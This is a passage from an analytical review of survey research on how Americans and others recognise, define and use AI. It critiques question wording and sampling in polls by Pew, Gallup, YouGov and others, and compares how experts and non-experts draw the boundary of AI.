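Pew's later wording is more careful. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) told respondents that "some thermostats" use AI, for instance to learn heating and cooling patterns, and then asked people with a thermostat whether theirs was one of them. They did the same for doorbells that recognise a person or a package. Only 13% of people with a thermostat said theirs uses AI. The word "some" avoids treating every product in a category alike, but owners still have to work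 out whether their own uses AI.

Even with better product descriptions, people would still disagree about what counts as AI. Someone who reserves "AI" for machines that hold a conversation might decide that none of the four email options qualifies, but Pew didn't offer "none of these" as an answer. She could choose the spam filter as the nearest thing and get the mark. If she chose "not sure" instead, she would lose the mark because her definition is narrower, not because she doesn't know how spam filters work.

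A very broad definition causes the opposite problem. In the European survey of 2021, a third of respondents ticked calculators as AI. Pew's quiz allows only one answer per question, and the correct one would usually seem the most obvious to such a person. She might get all six right while believing that scheduled emails and Bluetooth speakers are also AI, and her answers would not show it.

The 51% for spam filters is the share of people who picked them over three less plausible options after reading a short definition, not the share of Americans who would call a spam filter AI. The separate yes/no questions described earlier would come closer to measuring the latter.

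### Scores and concern about AI

People who scored higher on the quiz were less worried about AI. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made respondents more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both:

| Score | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) | Equally both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six correct | 31 | 21 | 47 |
| Three to five | 39 | 14 | 46 |
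| Two or fewer | 42 | 12 | 43 |

With a sample this large, an 11-point gap in concern between the top and bottom groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. A bad experience with the quiz can't explain it either, because the question about concern came before the quiz. But even among people with perfect scores, the concerned outnumbered the excited by 10 points.

High scorers were more often men, well educated and well off, and these groups tend to be more favourable to AI anyway. For instance, *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 57% of Americans with a four-year degree supported developing AI in the 2018 survey, compared with 29% of those with a high school education or less. Kennedy and colleagues don't adjust the concern figures for education, sex or income, and some or all of the gap in concern could disappear if they did. The gap therefore doesn't show that teaching people where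 companies use AI would make them less concerned.

What people count as AI might also affect how they say they feel about it. A respondent who thinks only of robots and surveillance might be more worried than one who also counts harmless examples such as playlists and spam filters, even if both feel the same about each product. Quiz scores may be related to what people count as AI, since 44% of those with perfect scores said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those with two or fewer correct answers. But high scorers also spent more time online, so they may really have used AI more.

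The trend since 2022 is another reason to be cautious about claiming that awareness of AI reduces concern. The share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. In the 2022 quiz, 47% of people who had heard a lot got every question right, compared with 4% of those who had heard nothing. Over the same period, *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports, concern rose from 38% to half of US adults. Other things changed in those years, including AI itself, so awareness may still have reduced concern, but not by enough to outweigh the other changes.

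### Quizzes since 2022

No one appears to have published a comparable quiz of a national sample in 2025 or 2026. The published questions from Pew's February 2026 survey cover chatbots, home devices and attitudes, but include no scored questions about which products use AI. Pew ran a nine-question quiz on digital knowledge in May 2023, but it did not repeat the 2022 quiz; according to IT-Online, its topics also included cybersecurity, technology companies and privacy law.

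More recently, in April 2026, YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34% correctly chose "large language model" while 48% weren't sure. This question measures something different from the Pew quiz, because a person can know the abbreviation without knowing that her email account uses AI, or the reverse.

Pew Research Center's six questions are still online as *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, which compares each visitor's score with the national average from December 2022. The chatbot question has probably become much easier since then. The spam question would be more informative to repeat, because people can follow years of news about chatbots without learning how their email is sorted. To make the scores comparable, Pew would also need to restore the sentence about learning human tasks, which it dropped from its opening question on AI in 2026.

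## Surveys that compare the products people use with the AI they report using

Recognition questions measure what people know about a product, but they don't show how many people use AI without realising it. To estimate that number, researchers have to ask the same people which products they use and whether they use AI. The polling firm Gallup did this in late 2024 with Telescope, an organisation that backs work on the social effects of technology. Their web survey covered 3,975 US adults.

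Gallup asked people which of six kinds of product they had used in the past week. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the products as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. Gallup counted all six as AI-enabled, and 99% of respondents had used at least one. But far fewer said yes when Gallup asked separately whether they had used an AI-enabled product that week.

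Journalists reported this second result in opposite ways. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* reports that 64% said they used AI, while Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, reports that 64% didn't realise they were using it. Jones is right, because according to Gallup (2025), 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product and almost two-thirds were unaware of doing so. The 64% is therefore everyone who didn't say yes. Only 1% of the sample had used none of the six products, so a researcher who treated the 64% as non-users would misclassify nearly all of them, going by Gallup's list.

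Brookings, a think tank in Washington, reports the direction of the result correctly but describes the 36% as people who realise that these products use AI. Gallup's question was about what people had used that week, so someone who had used ChatGPT and a weather app could say yes because of ChatGPT without knowing that the weather app uses AI. A "no" is ambiguous too. Jones reports that most respondents recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, though fewer recognised it in weather, map and streaming apps. Some people who know that Siri uses AI probably said no because they hadn't used it that week.

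### What the 99% depends on

Gallup counted people as using AI if they had used a product with AI anywhere in it. A shopping website might use AI to recommend products and detect stolen cards, while ordinary software fills the basket and adds up the bill. A customer who visits the site to reorder the same coffee would count as using AI, even if she ignored every recommendation. Weather apps are a harder case because some only display a forecast that a weather service has calculated from the physics of the atmosphere. Most specialists wouldn't call that AI if no trained model is involved.

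Respondents counted as users if they used any one of the six products, so the total depends heavily on whichever product is most widespread. In an earlier survey from 2017, Northeastern University and Gallup asked 3,297 Americans about six products with "AI elements". They found that 85% used at least one and 84% used navigation apps. Streaming services, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices and two kinds of voice assistant together added only one percentage point, because people who didn't use navigation apps rarely used any of the others.

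The rise from 85% to 99% is poor evidence that more Americans came to use AI. For 2024, Gallup dropped ride-sharing and smart home devices from the list and added weather apps, shopping websites and social media, all of which were already popular in 2017. Gallup also ran the 2017 survey by post but the 2024 survey online, which excludes people who never use the internet.

The 2024 list had no category for chatbots, but Gallup described people who had used five or six of the products as "frequent AI users" and compared their opinions with everyone else's. Someone who checks the weather, uses a map app, streams films, shops online and scrolls through Facebook would be a frequent AI user by this measure, even if they had never tried ChatGPT.

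Tech Brew quotes the survey's definition of AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is close to the one Zhang and Dafoe used. This definition doesn't settle which products belong on the list. Planning a route once took a person with a paper map, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it still requires human intelligence. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that there is "a lot of confusion" about what is just a computer program and what is truly AI. Some respondents surely are confused, but many apps are mostly ordinary software with a little AI, so a respondent who calls her weather app just a computer program may be right.

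Gallup got lower figures when it asked about features and types of AI instead of whole products. *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* reports that 65% of US adults used personalised content, such as apps that recommend films and products, at least weekly. The figures were 45% for voice assistants, 41% for smart devices and less than a third for generative AI. These categories don't cover weather or navigation apps, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 99%. But most streaming, shopping and social media services personalise what they show, and some of their regular users may not have thought of personalisation as something they "use".

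### How often people say they interact with AI

Pew measures contact with AI by asking, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" It does not list products. The table shows the answers in percentages (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey | Nearly all the time | Several times a day | Roughly once a day | Several times a week | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
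| December 2022 | 5 | 23 | 13 | 15 | 44 |
| February 2024 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 15 | 50 |
| August 2024 | 4 | 23 | 13 | 17 | 43 |
| June 2025 | 5 | 26 | 15 | 17 | 38 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 29 | 15 | 15 | 34 |

The share who said several times a day or more rose from 27% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026. (The rounded figures for 2022 add up to 28.)

In August 2024, 57% of Americans told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Three months later, only 36% told Gallup that they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. Both firms use panels recruited by random sampling, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions. People can "interact" with AI without choosing to, while "using" a product suggests a deliberate act. Pew also asked for an impression and offered no "never" or "not sure" option. Four of its five options meant several times a week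 or more, which may have led unsure respondents to think frequent contact is normal. The 21-point gap is more than twice the rise Pew recorded over three years.

The rise could mean that Americans use more AI, that they recognise more of the AI they already used, or both. More use is plausible, since 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024 and 49% said they used one by February 2026. But people's answers can also change while their habits stay the same. A woman who learns that her streaming service uses AI might change her answer from "less often" to "several times a day" without watching any more films. If her search engine then starts to show a labelled AI summary above the links, she has more contact with AI and is also more aware of it, and she might not know which of these changed her answer.

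Chatbots alone could account for the whole 9-point rise in reported interaction. In February 2026, 16% of adults used them several times a day or more. Hardly anyone can have done so in December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old. Chatbot use presumably grew more than reported interaction because many of the heaviest chatbot users already said they interacted with AI several times a day.

However, some people were thinking of more than chatbots. In 2026, at least 20% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day but did not use chatbots that often (36% minus 16%). Brookings points to a similar gap in August 2024, when 57% reported interacting with AI at least several times a week but only 33% had ever used a chatbot, so at least 24% must have been counting something else.

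The fall to 22% in February 2024 is also strange, because ChatGPT had been in the news for more than a year and Americans are unlikely to have cut back on AI. The questionnaire may partly explain it. Pew's primer, which mentioned recognising speech and pictures, came with the question about how much people had heard about AI. Pew lists no results for that question in February 2024, so respondents may not have seen the primer, and without its examples they might have thought of fewer kinds of AI.

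Pew changed the lead-up to the interaction question again in 2026. In June 2025, the primer appeared shortly before the question (Pew Research Center, 2025). In 2026 Pew dropped the primer and instead asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. People who had just typed "ChatGPT" might then have counted only chatbots, which would lower the figure, or been reminded how often they use one, which would raise it. The 5-point rise since June 2025 is therefore less certain than the sampling error suggests.

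### Asking owners about their own devices

Pew avoided counting every thermostat, doorbell and vacuum as AI by using the "some thermostats" wording described earlier. The questions also named brands such as Google Nest, Ring and Roomba. All figures are percentages.

| Device | Adults who have one | Owners who say theirs uses AI | Owners who aren't sure | Adults who say they have one that uses AI |
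|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 90 | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Doorbell | 68 | 27 | 4 | 18 |
| Vacuum | 92 | 14 | 2 | 13 |

Gallup counted every weather app as an AI product. If Pew had counted every thermostat the same way, it would have found that 90% of Americans have an AI thermostat, instead of 11%.

However, a question this precise no longer tests whether people recognise AI unaided. Owners only have to remember whether their thermostat is a Nest, or whether it adjusts itself. This may explain why so few were unsure, compared with 21% on the home-device question in the 2022 quiz. Brand names can also mislead people. Early Roombas mostly followed programmed rules, such as turning when they bumped into furniture, but an owner who sees the name in the question might say yes, and Pew had no way to check the answer.

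For smart speakers and smartwatches, Pew asked only whether people had one. It found that 35% had a smart speaker and 37% had a smartwatch. Gottfried and colleagues still discuss both under the heading of AI-enabled smart devices, so their report combines Gallup's approach with the more careful one. Gallup's approach is safer for smart speakers, which need speech recognition to answer spoken requests, than for smartwatches, which many people might use mainly to read messages and count steps.

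### AI summaries in search results

In the same survey, Pew asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. More people were unsure about this than about their devices, perhaps because search engines have long shown short extracts from websites in much the same place, so people can read the text there without noticing whether AI wrote it.

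Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, at least 11% read AI summaries without using a chatbot. These people could reasonably answer yes or no if a pollster asked whether they use AI, because the summaries appear whether or not they want them.

Search summaries may already affect how people answer more general questions about AI use. In July 2025, 60% of US adults said they had used AI to search for information, according to *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), a report on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC). In Pew's survey seven months later, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information. The questions differ in other ways, but some of AP-NORC's respondents were probably thinking of search summaries.

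### Surveys outside the United States

All the figures so far describe Americans. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked a mostly European sample which "AI-powered tools or applications" they had used in their free time. Translation tools and chatbots were the most common answers, each given by more than half of the 212 members of the public. About 20% had used virtual assistants, image generators or grammar correction. The order was similar among the study's 76 AI practitioners.

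In 2018, only 30% of Americans asked about AI ticked Google Translate. The newer survey offered translation as an example of an AI-powered tool, so respondents only had to remember whether they had used it. Its result therefore doesn't show that Europeans are better at recognising AI in translation. The figures are also not reliable estimates for Europe, because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public group worked in technology.

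The global survey of trust mentioned earlier covers many more people. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG began it in November 2024 and questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The full report (KPMG, 2025) compares people's use of common technologies with their awareness that those technologies involve AI. Tying awareness to particular technologies is a better way to study recognition than asking a single question about AI use in the past week.

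The Melbourne researchers also found that 66% of people said they intentionally used AI regularly, but about half said they didn't feel they understood AI or when and how it is used (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). The word "intentionally" makes the first figure easier to interpret, since few people would say they intentionally use a spam filter. The second figure is a self-rating, so it can't show which products people overlook.

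Gallup has since chosen a narrower definition for its international work. Before adding AI questions to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, it tested drafts in 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants often left out search tools and smart home devices when they explained what AI meant to them. Participants also found it more confusing than helpful when AI was defined abstractly, as devices doing things that usually require human thinking. That wording is close to the definition in the 2024 American survey, so some of the 64% may have been unsure what Gallup was asking.

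The final World Poll questions instead define AI by common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and name specific tools that people in each country are likely to know. This should make answers easier to compare between countries, but it limits the questions mostly to generative AI. Under this definition, someone who uses a map app and a spam filter but has never used a chatbot could correctly say she doesn't use AI.

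## What people think of first when they hear "AI"

For its World Poll, Gallup defined AI mainly by what chatbots and image generators do. Many Americans now think of the same tools first. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind", and they typed answers in their own words. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. The table shows all the results Pew published, in percentages.

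| First type of AI named | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29 |
| Robots and science fiction | 8 |
| Images and videos | 7 |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6 |
| The internet or technology in general | 4 |
| A negative view of AI | 4 |
| Search engines | 3 |
| Virtual assistants; news; social media | 2 each |
| Seven smaller categories, including medicine, scams and customer service assistants | 1 each |
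| AI agents; driverless cars; education | Under 0.5 each |
| Other | 16 |
| No answer | 8 |

According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the chatbot category includes people who named a brand, and the robot category includes people who named films such as *The Terminator*. The categories overlap in meaning. Someone who wrote "large language models" may well have been thinking of ChatGPT, and someone who wrote "fake videos" was probably thinking of what generative AI produces. Chatbots, language models, and images and videos add up to 42%, a rough and generous estimate of the share of adults who think first of generative AI. More than half gave some other answer or none.

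Spam filters, map apps, translation and film recommendations don't have categories of their own. A few people may have named them and had their answers counted under "other", but there can't have been many.

The survey's AI questions are unlikely to have prompted people to think of chatbots. Only one AI question came earlier in the Pew Research Center questionnaire. It was about how much people had heard of AI, and it named no products. Questions about search summaries, smart devices and chatbots came later.

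The 8% who gave no answer are a bigger problem, since fewer than 0.5% skipped the question before or the one after. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that people skip open questions more often because typing an answer takes more effort than picking one. Some of the 8% may also have had no particular type of AI in mind. If Pew had left out everyone who gave no answer, the figure for chatbots would be about 32%.

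### What a first answer leaves out

Fewer than one American in 200 named driverless cars first, but far more would probably count them as AI if asked directly.

In August 2023, YouGov ran two polls within two weeks of each other, each with 1,000 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel. The first asked whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI, and 69% said a self-driving car was. The second asked which of ten types of AI came closest to the one people thought of first, and only 4% chose autonomous vehicles. Most people who count self-driving cars as AI evidently think of something else first.

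The first of these polls also helps to interpret Pew's 2022 quiz, because YouGov described two of the products in nearly the same way. In the quiz, 68% picked the fitness tracker and 65% the customer-service chatbot. When YouGov's respondents judged each product separately, 76% said the chatbot was AI and only 46% said the tracker was, the lowest figure of the ten. Eight months of news about ChatGPT may have raised the chatbot's figure, but it wouldn't explain a 22-point drop for the tracker. The wrong options in Pew's quiz were weak, which probably made the tracker seem more widely recognised as AI than it was.

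### Did chatbots replace robots?

In the second August 2023 poll, reported in YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), robotic automation systems were the most common answer, at 20%. Text generation tools had 13%, customer support chatbots 10%, virtual assistants 9%, image generators and facial recognition 5% each, and translation 1%. Another 18% of respondents weren't sure.

Americans may not have shifted from thinking of robots in 2023 to thinking of chatbots by 2026. YouGov's list had no option for chatbots like ChatGPT, so a person who thought of ChatGPT had to choose between "text generation tool" and "customer support chatbot". Together, 23% chose one of these two options, slightly more than chose robots.

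YouGov also asked people to answer in their own words before showing them the list. It used AI to help analyse the replies, and the most common themes were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. It published no percentages for these themes, so chatbots may already have been ahead of robots in answers to an open question, the format Pew later used. YouGov's article describes its open question as being about what first comes to mind, but the published results quote a request to define AI.

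Survey results can differ greatly depending on whether people choose from a list or answer an open question. After the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of voters who saw a list of issues chose the economy as the one that mattered most to them, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. The format alone produced this 23-point gap, which is about as large as any change one could read into the YouGov and Pew figures. YouGov's text and image tools add up to 18%, or 28% with customer support chatbots, compared with Pew's 42% for generative AI.

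However, people usually give an answer more often when it's on a list, because the list reminds them of it and saves them typing. This could explain why 20% chose robots from YouGov's list and only 8% mentioned them in Pew's open question, even if nobody had changed their mind. It doesn't explain why the figure for chatbots was higher in the open question. A rise for chatbots is therefore easier to believe than a fall for robots, although YouGov's awkward labels may have kept its chatbot figures low.

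The age differences in the 2023 poll also fit a change already under way. Among adults under 30, 21% chose text generation tools and 19% chose robotic systems. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures were 5% and 25%. Answers differed similarly by income. People in households earning $100,000 or more chose text tools over robots by 25% to 13%, while those in households earning under $50,000 chose robots over text tools by 23% to 5%. The youngest, oldest and richest groups each had only about 200 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Younger and richer Americans may have tried ChatGPT sooner.

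### Older surveys and repeated questions

In July 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Kelley, Yang and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries, including the United States, to describe AI (*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021). The survey did not define the term. People often described computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian could think only of chess programs, but guessed that technology companies must be using AI somehow.

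Kelley and colleagues didn't publish percentages for these descriptions, but they did for another open question, about the feelings that "artificial intelligence" brings to mind. About 24% of people gave answers that the researchers classed as futuristic, which included any mention of robots, aliens, science fiction or the future. The figure was 19% in the United States and 38% in South Korea. When asked where they had learned about AI, 40% of people mentioned films or television shows, and only 13% mentioned using products that contain it. In 2026, half of American adults had used a chatbot and could draw on that experience.

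The British government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, has asked people in several years for one word that best represents how they feel about AI. People answered "robot" 228 times in the summer of 2022, 151 times in August 2023 and 103 times in the summer of 2024. The number of valid answers also varied, but a rough calculation suggests that the share answering "robot" fell too. In 2022, at most about 3,840 online respondents had heard of AI and could have answered, so "robot" made up at least about 6% of answers. In 2024, it made up 3% of 3,225 answers.

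The British report suggests that people may have come to understand AI more realistically. But the question was about feelings, so some people who would once have written "robot" for want of a better answer may have since formed an opinion. Mentions of "scary" rose from 292 to 444 over the same two years. Either way, "robot" was already becoming less common by August 2023, when robots topped YouGov's list in the United States.

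American data from about the same time seem to point the other way. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked around 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited participants through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped the 11,790 valid answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each).

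Over the period, people more often compared AI to robots, assistants, teachers and friends, and less often to computers and search engines. Of the 20 metaphors, 11 showed a significant trend, compared with about one expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each sentence better than "it". By this measure, human-like descriptions became about a third more common.

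The rise of the robot metaphor doesn't contradict the British trend, because people can compare AI to a robot while thinking of some other technology. One participant wrote that AI is like a "robot that tries to think", which is a reasonable description of ChatGPT. Another compared AI to Google pretending to be a human. We can learn from these answers how people think AI behaves, but we can only guess which products they had in mind. People's comparisons are still related to their attitudes. For example, those who likened AI to a thief tended to trust it less.

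Based on these surveys, more people probably think of chatbots when they hear "AI" than did in 2022, but nobody has measured how many more. Pew could do so by repeating its 2026 question. Until then, any trend in trust in AI over these years may partly reflect a change in what people take "AI" to mean.

### The description that Pew dropped

In June 2025, Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI after giving them an explanation of AI that used recognising speech and pictures as examples, and 47% said "a lot". Pew left out the explanation in February 2026, and the figure hardly changed, at 48%.

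This might suggest that the description made no difference. In a 2018 pilot, Kelley and colleagues also got similar answers with and without a definition. But Pew changed the wording for everyone at once, so nobody can separate its effect from that of eight more months of news about AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot rose by 7 points from each survey to the next. Growth may have levelled off in 2026, or it may have continued while the new wording lowered the figure by a few points. For instance, some people may have heard a lot about speech recognition but not thought of it without the description to remind them.

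Pew had a good reason to drop the sentence, whatever its effect, because the open question came next. People who had just read about recognising speech and pictures might have named those as the first type of AI that came to mind.

Pew also asks how much people have heard about AI chatbots, and the answers have moved closer to those for AI in general. In August 2024, 40% had heard a lot about AI but only 28% about chatbots. By February 2026 the figures were 48% and 44%. This would make sense if most of what Americans now hear about AI is about chatbots. But 13% had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 3% for AI, so "AI" must mean something other than chatbots to about one adult in ten.

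### Definitions at work and in daily life

What people mean by AI can also depend on the setting. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Texas Tech University, used two national surveys to collect Americans' lay definitions. One asked workers about AI in the workplace, and the other asked the general public about AI in everyday life. The researchers analysed the written answers with natural language processing, software that finds patterns in text, and added closed questions to see which kinds of people gave which definitions.

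Workers emphasised efficiency and automation, while the public connected AI with a variety of everyday technologies. The setting could explain this difference, since an accountant might think of invoices at the office and of her smart speaker at home, but the two surveys also questioned different groups. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to ask the same people about both settings or assign the setting at random.

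Differences in the questions probably explain much of why the second survey drew such varied answers, while so few people in Pew's survey named everyday products. Pew asked for one type of AI and mentioned no setting. The second survey asked people to define AI in daily life, which let them give several examples and pointed them towards products they use at home.

The study also found that people with greater trust in AI wrote more positive definitions. They may describe the same technology more kindly, or they may have a more pleasant technology in mind. For example, "a program that helps me write" and "a machine that takes people's jobs" could both be definitions of ChatGPT. Sentiment scores can't separate the two explanations because they measure only how positive the words are.

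### Answering for oneself or for society

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the survey firm Second Raven reports asking 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether they agreed with a statement from the polling company Ipsos: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20% disagreed. Straight after they answered, an AI interviewer asked them what they had been picturing.

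Most had been thinking of generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Others had pictured medical tools, fitness trackers, the algorithms behind search engines or virtual assistants, and some thought of AI only in abstract or futuristic terms. But Second Raven found its largest difference between people who considered only how AI affects individuals and those who also considered its effects on society, such as job losses or privacy.

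| What respondents considered | Share of sample (%) | More benefits (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only personal effects | 64 | 62 | 10 |
| Society as well | 36 | 31 | 39 |

With about 320 people in the first group and 180 in the second, a gap of 31 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the data in Second Raven can't support its conclusion that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, because nobody assigned people to the groups at random. Someone who already dislikes AI has more reason to think about job losses. The interview also came after the rating, so a person who had just disagreed may have mentioned job losses to justify her answer, even if she hadn't been thinking of them when she gave it.

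The sample may also have been unusually favourable to AI. Second Raven describes its overall result as familiar, but when Ipsos asked the question in 2025, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed, twice the share who disagreed in Second Raven's survey. People who are willing to be interviewed by an AI may like it more than most, or the two surveys may have offered the middle option differently. Second Raven also recommends this kind of interview as a remedy for misleading polls, so it has an interest in finding a dramatic result.

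Pew's February 2026 survey allows a rough check because it asked everyone about both kinds of effect. In that survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. For the impact on themselves, 23% said positive and 31% negative. Respondents were more pessimistic about society than about their own lives, as Second Raven's result would suggest, but the gap in positive answers was 7 points instead of 31. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew asked about the future and Ipsos about today's products. Still, much of Second Raven's gap probably comes from differences between the people in its two groups.

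Second Raven's interviews are good evidence that respondents have different things in mind when they rate "AI". They don't show how much the product a person pictures changes the rating, because Second Raven didn't publish separate ratings for people who pictured ChatGPT and people who pictured a fitness tracker.

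## How experts and non-experts draw the boundary of AI

Pollsters who score the public against an answer key assume that specialists would agree with the key. Researchers have to show specialists and other people the same examples to find out where the two groups differ. Fortuna and Gorbaniuk (2022), in *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, did this in Poland in May and June 2020, with 173 IT professionals and 338 people from outside the industry.

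### Fifty examples, from driverless cars to virtual reality

People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. Penguins and robins are both birds, but most people would think of the robin first. Psychologists measure this with typicality ratings. Fortuna and Gorbaniuk showed participants the names and photos of 50 examples of AI and asked how good an example each one was, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). They averaged the ratings and ranked the examples within each group. The table shows 12 of the 50.

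| Example | Rank, professionals | Rank, others | Rating, professionals | Rating, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 1 | 1 | 6.11 | 5.88 |
| Neural network | 3 | 43 | 5.93 | 4.44 |
| Skynet/Terminator | 7 | 30 | 5.46 | 4.88 |
| Chess program | 9 | 6 | 5.39 | 5.57 |
| Chatbot | 10 | 7 | 5.39 | 5.53 |
| Humanoid robot | 25 | 10 | 4.90 | 5.42 |
| Translation program | 29 | 34 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
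| Video recommendations | 30 | 42 | 4.38 | 4.46 |
| Product recommendations | 35 | 50 | 4.08 | 3.79 |
| Cyborg | 40 | 15 | 3.88 | 5.22 |
| Car navigation | 41 | 27 | 3.75 | 4.93 |
| Internet of things | 46 | 23 | 3.40 | 4.97 |

The widest gap was for neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, which the professionals ranked 40 places higher than the non-professionals did. The second widest gap was for cyborgs, which are part human and part machine and which the non-professionals ranked 25 places higher. The gap was 23 places for both Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the internet of things, the everyday devices that exchange data online.

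Fortuna and Gorbaniuk conclude that professionals gave high ratings to "invisible AI", software that works out of sight, while non-professionals gave high ratings to "visible AI", such as robots. After driverless cars, the professionals' top choices were facial recognition, neural networks and a system that can debate with people. The non-professionals chose a police robot, a humanoid robot that creates pictures and a social robot. This difference is only a tendency, as the non-professionals also had facial recognition, chess programs and chatbots in their top seven. The professionals also ranked Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, above chatbots, so science fiction may influence experts' idea of AI too.

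The result for neural networks is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because many of the non-professionals may not have known the term. A neural network is a technique rather than a product, and they rated their familiarity with it at only 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among professionals. Product recommendations are a better test, because the non-professionals were familiar with them (5.6) and still ranked them last. The professionals also ranked them low, at 35th.

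The ranks also don't show that the non-professionals gave higher ratings overall, averaging 4.95 compared with the professionals' 4.58. They rated 33 of the 50 examples higher than the professionals did. Video recommendations came 12 places lower in the non-professionals' ranking, even though they rated them slightly higher. They also rated translation programs slightly higher and car navigation more than a point higher. So the professionals weren't generally more willing to see everyday software as a good example of AI.

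Typicality ratings also can't show where people draw the boundary of AI. Someone who rates a penguin 2 out of 7 for how typical a bird it is still believes it is a bird, and a participant who gave recommendations a 3 might have said "yes" if asked directly whether recommendations use AI.

Fortuna and Gorbaniuk also used principal component analysis, which finds groups of examples that people tend to rate alike. Among professionals, the most important group consisted mainly of algorithms, including chatbots, recommendations and the software of driverless cars. Among non-professionals, it consisted of things that imitate living beings, such as humanoid robots, a robotic child and a virtual therapist. Ratings from both also produced a very similar group of machines that help people do difficult things, such as surgical and space robots.

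These participants were volunteers from online groups and company networks. Men made up 84% of the professionals but only 42% of the others, so gender could explain some of the differences between the two groups. IT professionals aren't necessarily specialists in AI, and these rated their own knowledge of it at 3.2 out of 5, not far above the non-professionals' 2.6. Everyone answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, which has since made people much more aware of one kind of "invisible" software.

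### Six technologies and four kinds of definition

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) ran two surveys of AI researchers in 2019, mostly through mailing lists, and analysed the answers of 98 researchers in the first and 86 in the second. The first survey dealt more directly with the boundary of AI. Researchers read a description of six technologies, without any definition of AI, and said how far they agreed that each was "AI-based".

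| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat (%) |
|---|---|
| Siri | 93 |
| Automated number-plate readers | 80 |
| Software that compares suspects' photos with jail photos | 74 |
| Roomba robot vacuum | 60 |
| Infrared camera | 11 |
| Binoculars | 0 |

Krafft and colleagues see a large degree of consensus among AI researchers on every technology except the Roomba. That description fits Siri and binoculars, but it fits the photo software less well, because about a quarter of the researchers gave an answer that would have been marked wrong in a public quiz.

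Still, the researchers counted more technologies as AI than some officials who deal with such systems did. In an earlier study, three of the same authors found that city employees in Seattle did not think of number-plate readers or the photo software as AI.

To compare definitions, Krafft and colleagues used a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It sorts definitions into four types, by whether they concern thinking or behaviour and whether they compare the machine with humans or with an ideal standard, such as reaching a goal efficiently. For example, "The science of making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" is about human behaviour. "Computer programming that learns and adapts" is classed as ideal thinking because it doesn't refer to humans.

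In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred an example definition of one of the two ideal types, and the figure was 66% when they chose between the types themselves. In the first survey, 72% of those who wrote their own definition also gave an ideal type, but only 18 people did so. The two coders initially agreed on the type for just 56% of the answers, which suggests that definitions of AI can be hard to classify even for people who study them.

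Policy documents were more likely than researchers to define AI by comparing it with humans. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 documents that governments, companies and campaign groups published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions.

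Krafft and colleagues worry that policymakers who define AI by human abilities will focus on future machines and overlook current ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and such a definition can easily include current technologies like Siri.

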